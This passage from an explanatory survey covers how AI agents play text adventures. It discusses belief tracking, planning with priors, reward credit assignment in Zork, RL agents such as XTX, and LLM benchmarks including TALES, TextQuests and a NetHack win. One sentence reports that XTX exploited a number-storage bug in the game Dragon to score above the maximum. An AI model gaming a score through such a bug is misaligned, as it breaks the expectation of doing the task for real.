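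*Belief-State Engine* (2026) makes a more basic objection to transcripts, that "text accumulation is not belief maintenance". In the apple example, a transcript records that the fridge was empty, but not that the apple now has a 0.75 probability of being in the cupboard, so the model has to work that out again on every turn. The paper proposes computing the belief state in a separate program and giving the language model only the result. This requires a POMDP model of the world, which is easy to get for a generated game but not for Zork.

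*Agent-BRACE* instead approximates a belief state in words. One language model maintains a list of claims about the game, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". A second model chooses commands using the goal, this list and the latest observation. *Agent-BRACE* trains both models on TextWorld quests and tests them on quests, treasure hunts and cooking games. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the system won 79.3% of games on average, against 74.0% for a model trained to act on the full history. In the cooking games, however, the full-history model won more often, 75.5% to 69.0%.

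Degrees of certainty seem to have mattered, since the average fell to 65.3% when the only labels were "confirmed" and "unknown". The evidence that the labels were accurate is weaker. The developers used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still worse than the 0.25 expected from chance, which is the score for giving every claim a probability of 50%, although the developers mistakenly describe 0.28 as the lower number. The calculation may be unfair to the system, though, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, as if not knowing whether a door is locked meant being certain that it isn't.

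A shorter memory can also stop an agent from wandering. *Memorilla* (2026) adds a trained memory to a 4-billion-parameter model. The model completed 24.2% of its TextWorld games with this memory and 18.6% with the full history. With the full history, it kept cycling between rooms it had already explored, and 71% of its attempts ran out of context, compared with 58% with the trained memory. The context limit was only 4,096 tokens, so the gap might be smaller for a model with more room. Without training, the same memory led to worse performance than the full history.

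### Planning on assumptions

An agent can remember only what it has already seen, so it must also decide how much to assume about the rest. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. An *aggressive* agent guesses every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the game rejects a command. A *conservative* agent relies only on what the instructions state or what it has observed. It might plan as far as the next unexplored room, read the description there and then extend its plan.

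Huang and colleagues tested both on 100 new Coin Collector maps with nine rooms each. Unlike in the original game, the agent is told which room contains the coin, but not how the rooms connect. They chose the maps so that some connections were much more common than others. In some runs, the aggressive agents received ten of these frequencies as *priors*, the probabilities an agent has before it observes anything. For example, 86% of the time, room 2 is directly east of room 1.

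They also built 100 household worlds based on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks available both as text and as a 3D simulation. Each world has five rooms, 15 containers or surfaces and 15 movable objects. The agent might have to put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet without knowing where either is. It gets no statistics, but the rooms have realistic contents, so a model can use its knowledge of homes.

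The table gives averages for agents that wrote their plans directly. The Coin Collector rows cover Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The household rows leave out Gemini, which played only ten household games. A failed attempt is a plan that ended in a rejected command, and a model call is one request to the language model.

| World | Type of agent | Success | Failed attempts per game | Model calls per game |
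| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Collector | Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin Collector | Aggressive, no priors | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coin Collector | Aggressive, with priors | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Household | Conservative | 100% | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Household | Aggressive | 99% | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Both types of agent nearly always succeeded. In Coin Collector, aggressive planning with priors used about 40% fewer model calls than conservative planning but failed far more often along the way. Without priors, it used only about 13% fewer calls and failed almost three times per game. Longer paths widened the gap on both measures. When the coin was five or six moves away, conservative agents needed 6.6 calls and hardly ever failed, while aggressive agents with priors needed 3.9 calls and failed 2.9 times.

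In the household worlds, aggressive planning without any statistics saved about 35% of the calls. That saving is much closer to the Coin Collector result with priors than to the one without, which suggests that the models made useful guesses about where things are in a home. The evidence is indirect, because Huang and colleagues did not test a household with its contents shuffled.

The comparison also never gave conservative agents the priors, since using them even to choose which exit to try would count as a commitment. The 40% reduction therefore combines the benefit of the priors with the benefit of planning far ahead. An agent with a proper belief state would behave in a way between the conservative and aggressive agents. Like the player searching for the apple, it would look in the most likely place first but be ready to find it empty. Huang and colleagues leave such agents to future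 work. The closest they tried was an agent that started aggressive and became conservative after a number of failures. In Coin Collector with priors, it averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls.

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that describe the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning, and leave a conventional solver to find the plan. In the household worlds, these agents succeeded in only 26% to 75% of games with DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but won at least nine of ten games with Gemini-3-Flash. The PDDL files show exactly what a model assumed. Models often wrote connections from the priors into the file before observing them, and did so more often when the stated probability was higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the priors nearly as facts.

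That conclusion is partly a product of the format, since the PDDL files had no way to record that a connection is 86% likely. It is reasonable for a model that has to write a complete map to include the likeliest connections. But Gemini also sometimes put a likely connection back into the file after observing that it did not exist, which is more telling. Its plans contradicted information it already had 0.79 times per game with priors, compared with 0.47 times without them. Under the update rule, one clear observation should have permanently reduced the probability of that connection to zero. The priors were also perfectly accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test maps, so the experiment did not test what happens when priors are wrong.

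A failed attempt did little harm in these games because the agent could make a new plan. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where good priors are available and mistakes are easy to undo, such as clicking the wrong link on a website. For work such as a laboratory procedure, they recommend making the extra model calls.

### How closely this resembles the physical world

Hidden information is easier to deal with in a text game than in a physical environment, mainly because the game's observations are free of noise. If TextWorld prints that the fridge is empty, it is empty. Suppose a robot's camera misses an apple one time in five. After the robot looks in the fridge and sees nothing, the probability that the apple is there is about 0.23, compared with 0.58 for the cupboard and 0.19 for the drawer. The robot should try the cupboard next, but if it finds nothing there, it should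 look in the fridge again before trying the drawer. A text-game agent never has a reason to search that way, and if it repeats a search, it has usually forgotten something.

Movement is just as reliable in TextWorld, unlike in an example from Kaelbling and colleagues. Their example has four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the others look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If an agent starts on an unknown square other than the goal and tries to go east twice without seeing the goal, it is on the last square with probability 0.74. In most text games, the name of the room would tell the agent where it is. Exceptions include the maze in Zork I, where many rooms have the same description and players drop objects to tell them apart.

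Objects in a text game also come with names. From the words "blue key", the agent learns that there is a separate object here, that it is a key and that it may fit the blue chest. A robot has to work this out from an image, and when it sees a blue key again an hour later, it has to decide whether this is the same key. Nothing in TextWorld changes unless the agent acts, so its information doesn't go out of date, whereas in a real home someone else may eat an apple that the robot saw earlier.

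Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on Crafter, a survival game that the player sees as images. It scored 17.6% on spatial questions, about half its 34.5% in the text games. People who had the log in front of them also did somewhat worse on Crafter, answering 59.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 65.6% in the text games. The games and many of the questions were different, so images are only one possible reason for the drop.

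## Why are long quests hard to learn from reward?

In Zork I, the player gets 4 points for taking a painting from an underground gallery. Reaching the painting requires at least a dozen commands. The table shows a playthrough by a trained agent, published by Hausknecht and colleagues, without two early commands that only open the mailbox and take the leaflet. The last column is the agent's estimate, just before each command, of the discounted points still to come.

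| Command | What happens | Points | Agent's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| south | South side of the house | 0 | 19.56 |
| east | Behind the house | 0 | 22.05 |
| open window | The window opens | 0 | 25.55 |
| west | Kitchen | 10 | 28.65 |
| west | Living room | 0 | 21.32 |
| push rug | A trap door appears | 0 | 23.47 |
| open trap door | Stairs lead down into darkness | 0 | 26.00 |
| take all | The player has the lantern and a sword | 0 | 28.88 |
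| down | Cellar; the trap door shuts | 25 | 31.94 |
| turn on lantern | The player can see | 0 | 7.35 |
| south | Edge of a chasm | 0 | 8.31 |
| east | Gallery | 0 | 9.46 |
| take painting | The player has the painting | 4 | 10.64 |

Ten of the 13 commands earn no points. The kitchen and the cellar are natural *subgoals*, since the game awards points for reaching them. The lantern is a *prerequisite* that earns no points, although the player can't get past the cellar without it. Forgetting it is also hard to undo, because the trap door shuts behind the player. The player gets the 25 points for entering the cellar with or without a light, so an agent can learn from the reward to go downstairs too early.

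The agent had learned to avoid this trap. With the trap door open and the lantern still in the living room, it valued *down* at 24.94, almost the same as the 25 points for entering the cellar with no reward afterwards. It valued *take all* higher, at 28.88, but valued *take brass*, which picks up only the lantern, at 14.72. It seems to have learned that the phrase *take all* was useful, rather than the lantern itself.

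After taking the painting, the agent immediately put it down again. The game gives more points for putting treasures in the trophy case, which would have taken about five commands: go north, climb a chimney to the kitchen, go west, open the case and put the painting inside. The agent assigned a slightly higher value to dropping the painting than to walking on with it. It had apparently not learned that the painting had any further use.

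The effects of some actions take longer to matter. In *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) give the example of a submerged room in Zork I that the player can visit only after using controls elsewhere to drain a reservoir. They draw the game as a graph that shows which items the player must have and which places the player must have visited to get each reward. A *bottleneck* is a state that every route to the later rewards must pass through. The spot behind the house is a bottleneck because the window there is the only way into the kitchen.

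### The arithmetic of a ten-step quest

Suppose a quest takes ten commands, and at each step the game offers ten admissible commands, of which one is right. An agent that plays at random and starts again after every mistake has a (1/10)¹⁰ chance of success per attempt, so it needs 10¹⁰ attempts on average. Although most attempts end at the first command, that many take about 11 billion commands, or 14 months at TextWorld's 300 steps per second.

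Now suppose that the game rewards every correct step and that mistakes change nothing. The agent needs ten guesses on average to find each command, so it finishes after about 100. Two changes produced this improvement, and they have different effects:

| Reward | Mistakes change nothing | Mistakes send the agent back to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For every correct step | 100 commands | 505 commands |
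| Only for finishing | 100 commands | 11 billion commands |

If mistakes are harmless, a random player finishes the quest in about 100 commands, even without rewards along the way. But with only one reward at the end, it can't tell which ten of those commands mattered. This is the credit assignment problem. If mistakes send the agent back to the start, a reward for each correct step lets it repeat the commands that worked. It still makes about 100 guesses, and it spends about 405 more commands retracing its route.

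TextWorld's intermediate reward moves a game from the bottom row of the table to the top. Zork I does not reward every step, and a wrong command often has an effect in between, such as taking the player to another room. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that rewards in a human walkthrough of the game were 9 steps apart on average and 51 at most.

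### How a reward reaches earlier commands

Many agents learn values by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each step with the next. Suppose the agent reads the text o, enters the command c, receives the reward r and then reads the text o′. It moves its estimate Q(o, c) towards

```
r  +  γ × max Q(o′, c′)
```

where the maximum is over the commands c′ that are now available. The first time an agent enters the cellar, only its estimate for *down* rises. Later updates raise the estimate for taking the lantern, then for opening the trap door, then for pushing the rug. The reward spreads backwards in this way, but only after the agent has found it at least once.

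The discount factor γ shrinks a reward for each step between the agent and that reward. In the table above, each estimate between rewards is roughly 0.9 times the next one, which is consistent with a γ of about 0.9. At that setting, a reward of 10 points is worth 3.5 points from ten steps away and 0.0003 points from a hundred steps away. Across the 51-step gap in Zork I, it is worth 0.05 points, and the errors in the agent's estimates could easily be larger than that. With γ at 0.99, the same reward is worth 9.0 points from ten steps away and 3.7 from a hundred. But a higher γ makes each estimate depend on more of the future, so it is harder to learn accurately.

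### Jericho

Researchers usually study this problem in human-written games with Jericho, which extracts a game's vocabulary and command templates. Zork I has 697 words and 237 templates with up to two blanks each, so an agent that fills in templates has about 115 million possible commands (237 × 697²).

Jericho lists a command as admissible if trying it changes the game's object tree, so it can miss commands whose effects the game stores elsewhere. Tuyls and colleagues found the lists incomplete in eight of the twelve games they used and added the missing commands from walkthroughs.

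Jericho offers five simplifications, or *handicaps*. Researchers can fix the game's randomness, save and restore the game, use its templates and vocabulary, read its object tree, and get the list of admissible commands. Hausknecht and colleagues ask researchers to report which handicaps they use. Hausknecht and colleagues also sort games into three difficulty classes and put Zork I, whose walkthrough takes 400 steps, in the middle one.

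### From DRRN to XTX

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015), is the simplest of the main agents. One part of the network turns the observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each available command. DRRN then estimates the value of each command given the observation and usually picks one with a high value. Because these estimates depend on the words of the command, DRRN can apply what it has learned to similar commands it hasn't tried.

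In Hausknecht and colleagues' tests, DRRN averaged 32.6 of the 350 points in Zork I after 1.6 million training steps. This agent produced the painting playthrough, but its average is slightly below the 35 points for entering the kitchen and the cellar. A version that filled in templates instead of using the list scored 9.9. Hausknecht and colleagues attribute the lack of progress underground to darkness, mazes, fighting and a limit on how much the player can carry. They also ended each playthrough after 100 valid commands, so even a perfect agent could not have finished the game.

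*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) presents KG-A2C, an agent that composes its own commands. As it plays, it builds a *knowledge graph* of facts, such as what is in the room and what the player is carrying. To compose a command, it chooses a template and fills the blanks mainly with objects from the graph, since a player can rarely use something they have never seen. It uses the list of admissible commands only as a training signal that pushes it towards valid templates and objects.

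The graph narrowed the search for commands, but KG-A2C still explored by sampling from its current policy. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that agents that explore this way got stuck at bottlenecks because they found the right sequence of actions too rarely to learn it.

The agent MC!Q*BERT builds a knowledge graph by asking a language model questions such as "What am I carrying?" and gets a bonus for each new fact. If its results stop improving for a set number of steps, it treats this as a bottleneck. It then returns to earlier states on its best route and trains a new policy from there, in case it missed something it needs, such as a lantern. The final agent is a chain of these policies, each leading to the next bottleneck.

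Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe MC!Q*BERT as the first learning agent to get past the grue in the cellar, but DRRN had done so in a playthrough from the year before, although it may not have done it consistently. A more serious limitation is that MC!Q*BERT relies on the game behaving identically every time to return to an earlier state. If the outcome of a fight can vary, the same commands may not lead back to that state.

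XTX, short for "exploit then explore", also goes back to promising places but gets there by playing. Tuyls and colleagues divide each playthrough into two phases:

1. The agent imitates ten of its own past playthroughs, which it selects for high scores and few steps. It continues until it matches the best score among them or has played as many steps as the longest.
2. It then switches to a DRRN-like policy that gets a bonus for unfamiliar commands. A network sees the text before and after a command and tries to guess the command. The worse the guess, the larger the bonus. This phase lasts at least 50 steps unless the game ends.

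XTX averaged 103.4 points in Zork I with the randomness fixed. Tuyls and colleagues say this is more than double what earlier methods achieved, which would put KG-A2C and MC!Q*BERT below about 52 points. XTX also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which reached roughly 75 points in Gerrits's test, but XTX had practised this one game for 800,000 steps.

Comparisons with simpler agents, also with the randomness fixed, show why both phases matter:

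| Agent | Average score | Best playthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRRN | 40.3 | 55.0 |
| Exploration bonus, no imitation | 44.1 | 105.0 |
| Imitation, then random exploration | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| XTX | 103.4 | 152.7 |

(The best scores are averages over three training runs. DRRN did better here than in the 2019 test, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.)

In a typical run, the agent with only an exploration bonus reached about 105 points at some point, but it averaged 44.1 because it could not reliably find its way back. The agent that imitated its past successes and then explored at random could go back but found little new. XTX needed both abilities, and its average was still about 50 points below its best. Its imitation policy receives only the latest observation and the last two commands, so it may be unable to tell some situations apart.

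In another game, Dragon, XTX exploited a bug in how the game stores numbers and averaged 96.7 points, above the supposed maximum of 25.

### Combining a language model with planning

An agent that starts with no knowledge has to discover that lanterns are useful in the dark, but a language model already contains some of this knowledge. *PriorZero* combines a language model with planning. Its agent learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how commands will change the situation and what rewards will follow. Before each move, the agent uses this network to search through possible futures.

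The 3-billion-parameter language model reads the recent history, writes a short analysis and gives a probability to each admissible command. The agent averages these probabilities with the world model's own, but only for the first move of the search. The world model represents later positions only as numbers, so the language model has no text to read for them.

In one example from the game Detective, an agent kept walking north into an empty closet and back. The world model assigned a probability of 0.59 to going north again and 0.24 to going west, while the language model assigned 0.02 and 0.95. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives west about 0.60 and north about 0.31, which helps the search break out of the loop.

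The world model helps with credit assignment. After each move, the agent adds the next few rewards to the predicted value of the position they lead to, then subtracts the value it predicted before the move. If the result is positive, training makes the language model more likely to choose that command. Taking the lantern could count as a good move immediately if the world model has learned that having it leads to more points.

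On Zork I, PriorZero ended training with a higher score than UniZero, the same kind of planner without a language model. Its performance levelled off lower when the language model could not learn, and collapsed when the language model started learning before the world model's values were reliable or when the agent did not search ahead. *PriorZero* shows the Zork result as a learning curve and does not compare it with XTX, so it is unclear which agent gets further. The language model's training data may also have included text about Zork, in which case some of PriorZero's advantage comes from recall.

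### What the handicaps removed

Exploration and credit assignment remained difficult for all these agents, but the handicaps made other parts of the games much easier. The handicap with the largest effect is the list of admissible commands, from which DRRN, XTX and PriorZero choose directly. The list can contain the answer to a puzzle. In Zork I, a person in the Loud Room has to think of saying *echo*, which is admissible only there, while an agent with the list can find it by trying at most about fifty commands.

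Agents also usually receive the room description and their inventory on every turn without using moves on *look* and *inventory*, so they have less to remember. Fixing the game's randomness also helps them. When Tuyls and colleagues let it vary, XTX's average score in Zork I fell from 103.4 to 67.7.

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried using RL to train an agent that wrote commands for household tasks one token at a time instead of choosing them from a list. The agent earned a reward only for completing a task. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the agent made no meaningful progress.

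That figure seems to be wrong. The agent used BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows 7.02 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens, so the chance of producing a particular one at random is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Shorter commands are much more likely, and several may be valid at once, but an agent typing at random would still almost never produce a valid command. To earn its first reward, it would have to produce several in the right order.

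The obvious remedies did not work either. Agents given lists of commands from TextWorld quickly memorised their training games without learning what objects were for, and they failed completely in the 3D version of the tasks. Filling in templates sometimes produced thousands of candidate commands per step. Shridhar and colleagues therefore gave up on RL and used imitation learning, in which a rule-based expert shows the agent the right command at each step, so the agent can start learning without first finding a reward by chance.

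## How far do language models get in whole games?

RL agents such as XTX practise a single game for hundreds of thousands of commands, whereas a language model can start playing straight away. In this *zero-shot* play, the model gets no training or worked examples for the task. It doesn't have to learn from rare rewards, but it still has to explore, remember what it has done and work out what each puzzle requires.

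In 2025, the best models scored close to full marks on generated games but earned less than a sixth of the points in human-written ones. In 2026, newer models won a small unpublished dungeon game and the much larger NetHack, both with a lot of help from the software around them.

### Generated and human-written games

Cui and colleagues built TALES from 122 games in five collections and tested 34 models on them. The instructions were short: finish the game with the highest score, reply with a single short phrase, and try *help* when stuck. Models had no list of admissible commands and no advice about particular games. To limit costs, Cui and colleagues stopped every playthrough after 100 commands. Microsoft has since published a leaderboard with later results, which the last column of this table uses:

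| Collection | Games | Best score in the paper | Best score on the leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld (cooking) | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 91.8% | 95.8% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 12 | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| ScienceWorld (school science tasks) | 30 | 82.3% | 93.1% |
| Jericho (human-written games) | 54 | 13.4% | 16.1% |

The cap explains only part of the low Jericho scores, since a player who follows the walkthroughs can earn 57% of the points within 100 commands. Nobody playing for the first time would get that far, because a walkthrough includes no exploring, but the models scored far lower. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.4%, but it played each game only once, while Cui and colleagues normally ran each game five times. OpenAI's o3, with its reasoning effort set to high, scored 16.1%. The leaderboard includes no models from 2026.

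The overall TALES score doesn't show this gap because it averages over all 122 games. A model that got full marks in every generated game and no points in Jericho would score 56%, and the leader, o3 at medium effort, scores 58.7%.

The human-written games are harder partly because of their length. Some take only 17 commands, but others take more than 500. They also have little in common. One follows an office worker through an ordinary morning, and another is a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. Most of the rules of one cooking game also apply in the next, whereas each Jericho game has its own.

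### Simon Says

Cui and colleagues also wrote a game with no puzzles, Simon Says With Memory. The opening text lists a series of commands, and the model has to enter them in order. Each correct command earns a point, and a wrong one restarts the game. Since the model is given the complete solution, the game tests little more than whether it can follow instructions and keep track of which command comes next.

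Only nine of the models did well on the hardest version, which has 100 steps. A model that copies each command correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of entering all 100 without a mistake, and at 99.9% the chance is 90%. Ordinary games usually allow more mistakes, since many wrong commands change nothing, but small error rates that would not matter in a short conversation still matter in these games.

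Success at Simon Says correlated strongly with progress in the other games (r = 0.83), probably in part because weak models do badly at everything. The test is much less informative about strong models. Nearly all of those that Cui and colleagues examined closely got almost full marks, yet still did badly in Zork I. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which did poorly at Simon Says but had the best ScienceWorld score of any reasoning model in the paper.

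### What hints change

*TextQuests* tests models on 25 Infocom games with a limit of 500 commands. The model sees the full history of the game, including its own earlier reasoning. The software saves the game at every step, so the model can go back to any earlier point, much as people restore a saved game after dying.

The benchmark measures progress by checkpoints, which are puzzles and milestones a player has to get through to finish a game, rather than by the points the game awards. A model's progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any time.

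Each model plays once without hints and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its context. The booklets are not walkthroughs. They give hints in stages, and many are cryptic, so the model still has to work out how a hint applies to its situation. These are some of the results:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 33.4 |
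| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 6.1 |

GPT-5's progress nearly doubled with hints. It could evidently phrase commands and carry out long plans once it had a goal, so much of its trouble without hints came from failing to work out what to aim for. But hints both explain puzzles and save exploration by showing the player where to look, and the benchmark can't separate these two effects.

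Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini did about equally well without hints, but Gemini got almost twice as far with them. Testing the models only without hints would have missed this difference. Grok 3 mini may have been worse at carrying out plans, or at finding the relevant hint in a long booklet.

Even with the booklets, most models failed to finish most of the games. More time would probably not have helped much, since longer runs brought only minimal further progress.

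### Zork I in February 2026

Gerrits tested six chatbots on Zork I, counting the same model with different reasoning settings as separate chatbots. Each run lasted up to 500 commands. That is more than twice the 228 moves needed by a player who already knows the solution, according to Affine Layer, a website that discusses the game as a test for AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at about 75 points, and the six chatbots averaged less than 10% of the available points.

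Gerrits tried two sets of instructions. The basic set included little more than the fact that the chatbot was playing Zork and should reply only with commands. The advanced set drew on the original manual and covered how to move and fight, the danger of the dark, and the need to put treasures in the trophy case. Scores were about the same with both. Extended thinking, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, made no clear difference either.

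These null results are weak evidence, because five runs per setting can reveal only large effects, as Gerrits acknowledges. The total number of runs is also unclear. Gerrits reports 40, but six chatbots with two sets of instructions and five runs each would make 60.

The TALES leaderboard also suggests that extra reasoning makes little difference in human-written games. On Jericho, o3 scored 14.2% at low effort, 15.7% at medium and 16.1% at high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.5% with reasoning and 13.0% without. This may be partly because Cui and colleagues discarded the model's reasoning after every command, so its reasoning on one turn sometimes contradicted its conclusions from the turn before.

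Gerrits argues that a human player would benefit from the manual and would not keep retrying failed actions. But no people took part in the study, so it is hard to say whether 10% of the points is a bad result for a first attempt at a difficult game.

In a small trial for *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) invited people at the Recurse Center, a programming retreat, to play Zork for an hour through the same interface as the models. Newcomers to the game got no further than the models, and Claude Sonnet got further than the newcomers.

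Aiken does not say how many people played or what they scored, and an hour is a short time for a game like this. The models had up to 500 turns, while the people had as many as they could fit into the hour. Even so, the trial is a reason not to treat a low score in Zork as proof that a model lacks abilities that ordinary people have.

### A ten-room dungeon

Gerrits suggests that larger models and more training data would probably not fix the failures. Later in 2026, two games provided some evidence against that view.

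One game was the ten-room dungeon that James wrote from scratch in April so that no walkthrough could exist. The player has to find three keys and unlock a final door. In the hardest puzzle, a crank rotates a room two rooms away, opening and closing passages that the player can't see. A diagram on the wall beside the crank changes with every turn, and earlier models tended to mistake the diagram for what the crank controlled. They also had trouble lining up the openings, because the south side of the rotating room has to meet the north side of the room below it.

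James gave the models a *harness*, software that supplies a language model with observations, memory or tools. This harness made the model keep a map, a list of hypotheses and a cause-and-effect diagram. Before each command, the model also had to consider which action would give it the most information about its hypotheses.

In June, James's *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* reported that recent models all failed, although some got through the rotating room by luck. In July, his *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* compared two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out what the crank did but didn't add it to its diagram of causes. Claude Fable 5 added it correctly, but in a single trial, which James described as thin evidence.

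Claude Opus 5 then finished the whole dungeon in 76 turns, where a perfect player would need 48. It discovered the effect of the crank partly by accident. It first guessed that the crank moved the entrance room, then that it opened a lock elsewhere. On the way back from checking the lock, it found that a new passage had opened and corrected its diagram.

Another puzzle required focusing light through a magnifying glass. Opus 5 spent seven turns on failed attempts and tried three wrong hypotheses before it solved it. James had adjusted the harness the night before, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the success.

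### The NetHack win

NetHack is a dungeon game that draws its map with letters and symbols, and the player acts by pressing keys. It is therefore not strictly a text game, but it requires even longer sequences of actions than text games do. It generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player can't win by following a walkthrough, and death is normally final.

Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny knows of no earlier win by a language model. In January, Kenny had tried other models with a hand-built harness, and they struggled. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness. It left tedious tasks to ordinary code and kept its notes in files, so it didn't have to rely on one long conversation.

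The model could also consult guides and the game's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and item. The win is therefore better evidence that the model can use knowledge over a long game than that it can discover how an unfamiliar world works. Kenny chose NetHack to test this use of knowledge, because a model may correctly explain how to deal with a monster and then fail to do it when the monster appears.

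### How much one run can prove

Results from single runs are unreliable because the same model's score on the same game can vary widely. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* scores models by how many achievements they collect in the opening turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash played seven games six times each. In Lost Pig its scores stayed between 40% and 46%, but in So Far they ranged from 0% to 71%.

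Scores from repeated runs of the game 9:05 ranged from 53% to 86%. The same test compared 17 models on a single run each, and 12 of them scored within that range, so most of the ranking could change if the models played again.

A win is more informative than a middling score, since an agent can't survive 37,140 turns of NetHack by luck alone. It shows that the system can win under those conditions, but not how often. An agent with a 10% chance of winning would have a 27% chance of at least one win in three attempts. People are also more likely to write about a win than a failure, so published successes are a poor guide to reliability.

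### Have the models memorised the solutions?

Walkthroughs, hint books and speedrun guides for Zork have been online for decades, so language models have very likely seen them. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that several models trained on playthroughs, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned Zork in its reasoning. Aiken points out that the low scores would then be odd, since a model that could recall a walkthrough should be able to finish the game at once.

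The Simon Says results help explain this. Strong models could follow a long list of commands when it was in their context, but they couldn't follow a solution they had presumably seen only in training. They may have trouble recalling the right part of the solution at the right moment.

A walkthrough is a sequence of commands from a fixed starting point. A player who has strayed from it must know where they are and which steps they have done to rejoin it, and models are often wrong about both. In one of Gerrits's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 entered the maze in Zork I and noted that the maze "has a specific solution". It did not state the solution, and decided to mark its path or try different directions.

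The gain from hints in *TextQuests* also suggests that GPT-5 could not reliably recall them from training. Infocom sold its games in the 1980s, so their hints have had a long time to reach the web, yet putting the hint booklets in GPT-5's context still helped a lot.

Memorisation is more of a problem for interpreting high scores. In Zork's Loud Room, where the answer is *echo*, a model that types the word as soon as it arrives has probably remembered the solution. Aiken therefore built zork-bench so that it can change the game's facts, for example by replacing the jewelled egg in the tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom.

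Comparing a model's scores on the original and altered versions would give an estimate of how much of its original score comes from memory. The estimate could be too low if the altered game keeps the original map, because a remembered route would still work. As of April 2026, Aiken had published results only for the original facts.

At least one user has since reported that Claude finished Zork I. It played from the command line, used some puzzle solutions from its training and looked up a few others on the web. It still had to map the maze itself by marking rooms.

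### Loops, lost locations and forgotten objects

The same mistakes turn up in most of these tests, and the most visible is repetition. In Zork I, Cui and colleagues saw even strong models repeat commands that had failed or cycle between the same few places. In Gerrits's runs, ChatGPT entered long series of similar commands without making progress, and only Claude ever used the option to give up.

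Some loops begin when a model misinterprets why a command failed. ALFWorld answers every failed command with "Nothing happens", whether the wording was wrong or the action was impossible. The player can carry only one object at a time, and a model that is already holding something often fails to infer that it must put it down before picking up the object it needs. The uninformative reply is partly responsible, but models made similar mistakes in ScienceWorld, which gives informative replies. One model worded a pick-up command incorrectly and then left the room without the object.

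Looping seems to have declined more than any other failure in newer models. James saw it less often as the models improved, and when Opus 5's attempts with the magnifying glass failed, it revised its hypotheses.

There is less evidence on losing track of places. In *TextQuests*, models playing Zork I remembered dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. A map does not necessarily help. Aiken compared models that had no map, drew their own or started with a complete one. Those that drew their own explored at similar rates, while results with a complete map varied widely between models. Aiken suspects that the complete map took up too much of the context. Over 500 turns, most models found fewer than half the rooms. Opus 5 kept track of its location well enough to win with the map in James's harness, but that game has ten rooms and Zork I is many times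 larger.

Models also lose track of what they are carrying. In 9:05, Claude Opus 4 drove back for a wallet that it already had. In one of Gerrits's runs, Claude dropped objects to mark its way through the maze. This is the usual human solution, though Gerrits doubts that a human would do it. Claude's mistake was dropping its lantern, and it later arrived in a dark area without it.

In another run, Claude was carrying too much to climb the chimney to the kitchen. It dropped a painting and a bag but kept its sword, so it arrived at the trophy case with no treasure to put in it. It then went back down through the trap door, which shut behind it again.

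Opus 5 made a similar mistake when it put down the lantern that it needed for the magnifying glass, and it almost left without the lantern before going back. The NetHack win is stronger evidence that an agent can manage its possessions over a long game, although GPT-6 Astra kept its memory in files and could check its inventory at any time. NetHack also keeps the explored part of each level on the screen, so the model did not have to build a map from prose, as it would have to in Zork.

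## Do agents get better by playing?

An agent can do well in a text game for four reasons that people call learning. It may have known the game beforehand, like a language model that has read a Zork walkthrough. It may work something out during a playthrough, as Claude Opus 5 did with the crank in James's dungeon. It may improve from one playthrough to the next by carrying something over when the game restarts. Or its developers may have changed its *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, as they did with XTX. Each claim needs different evidence:

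| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The agent knew the game beforehand | It does better on the original game than on a version with altered facts |
| It adapted within a playthrough | Its later commands depend on something it found out earlier in that playthrough |
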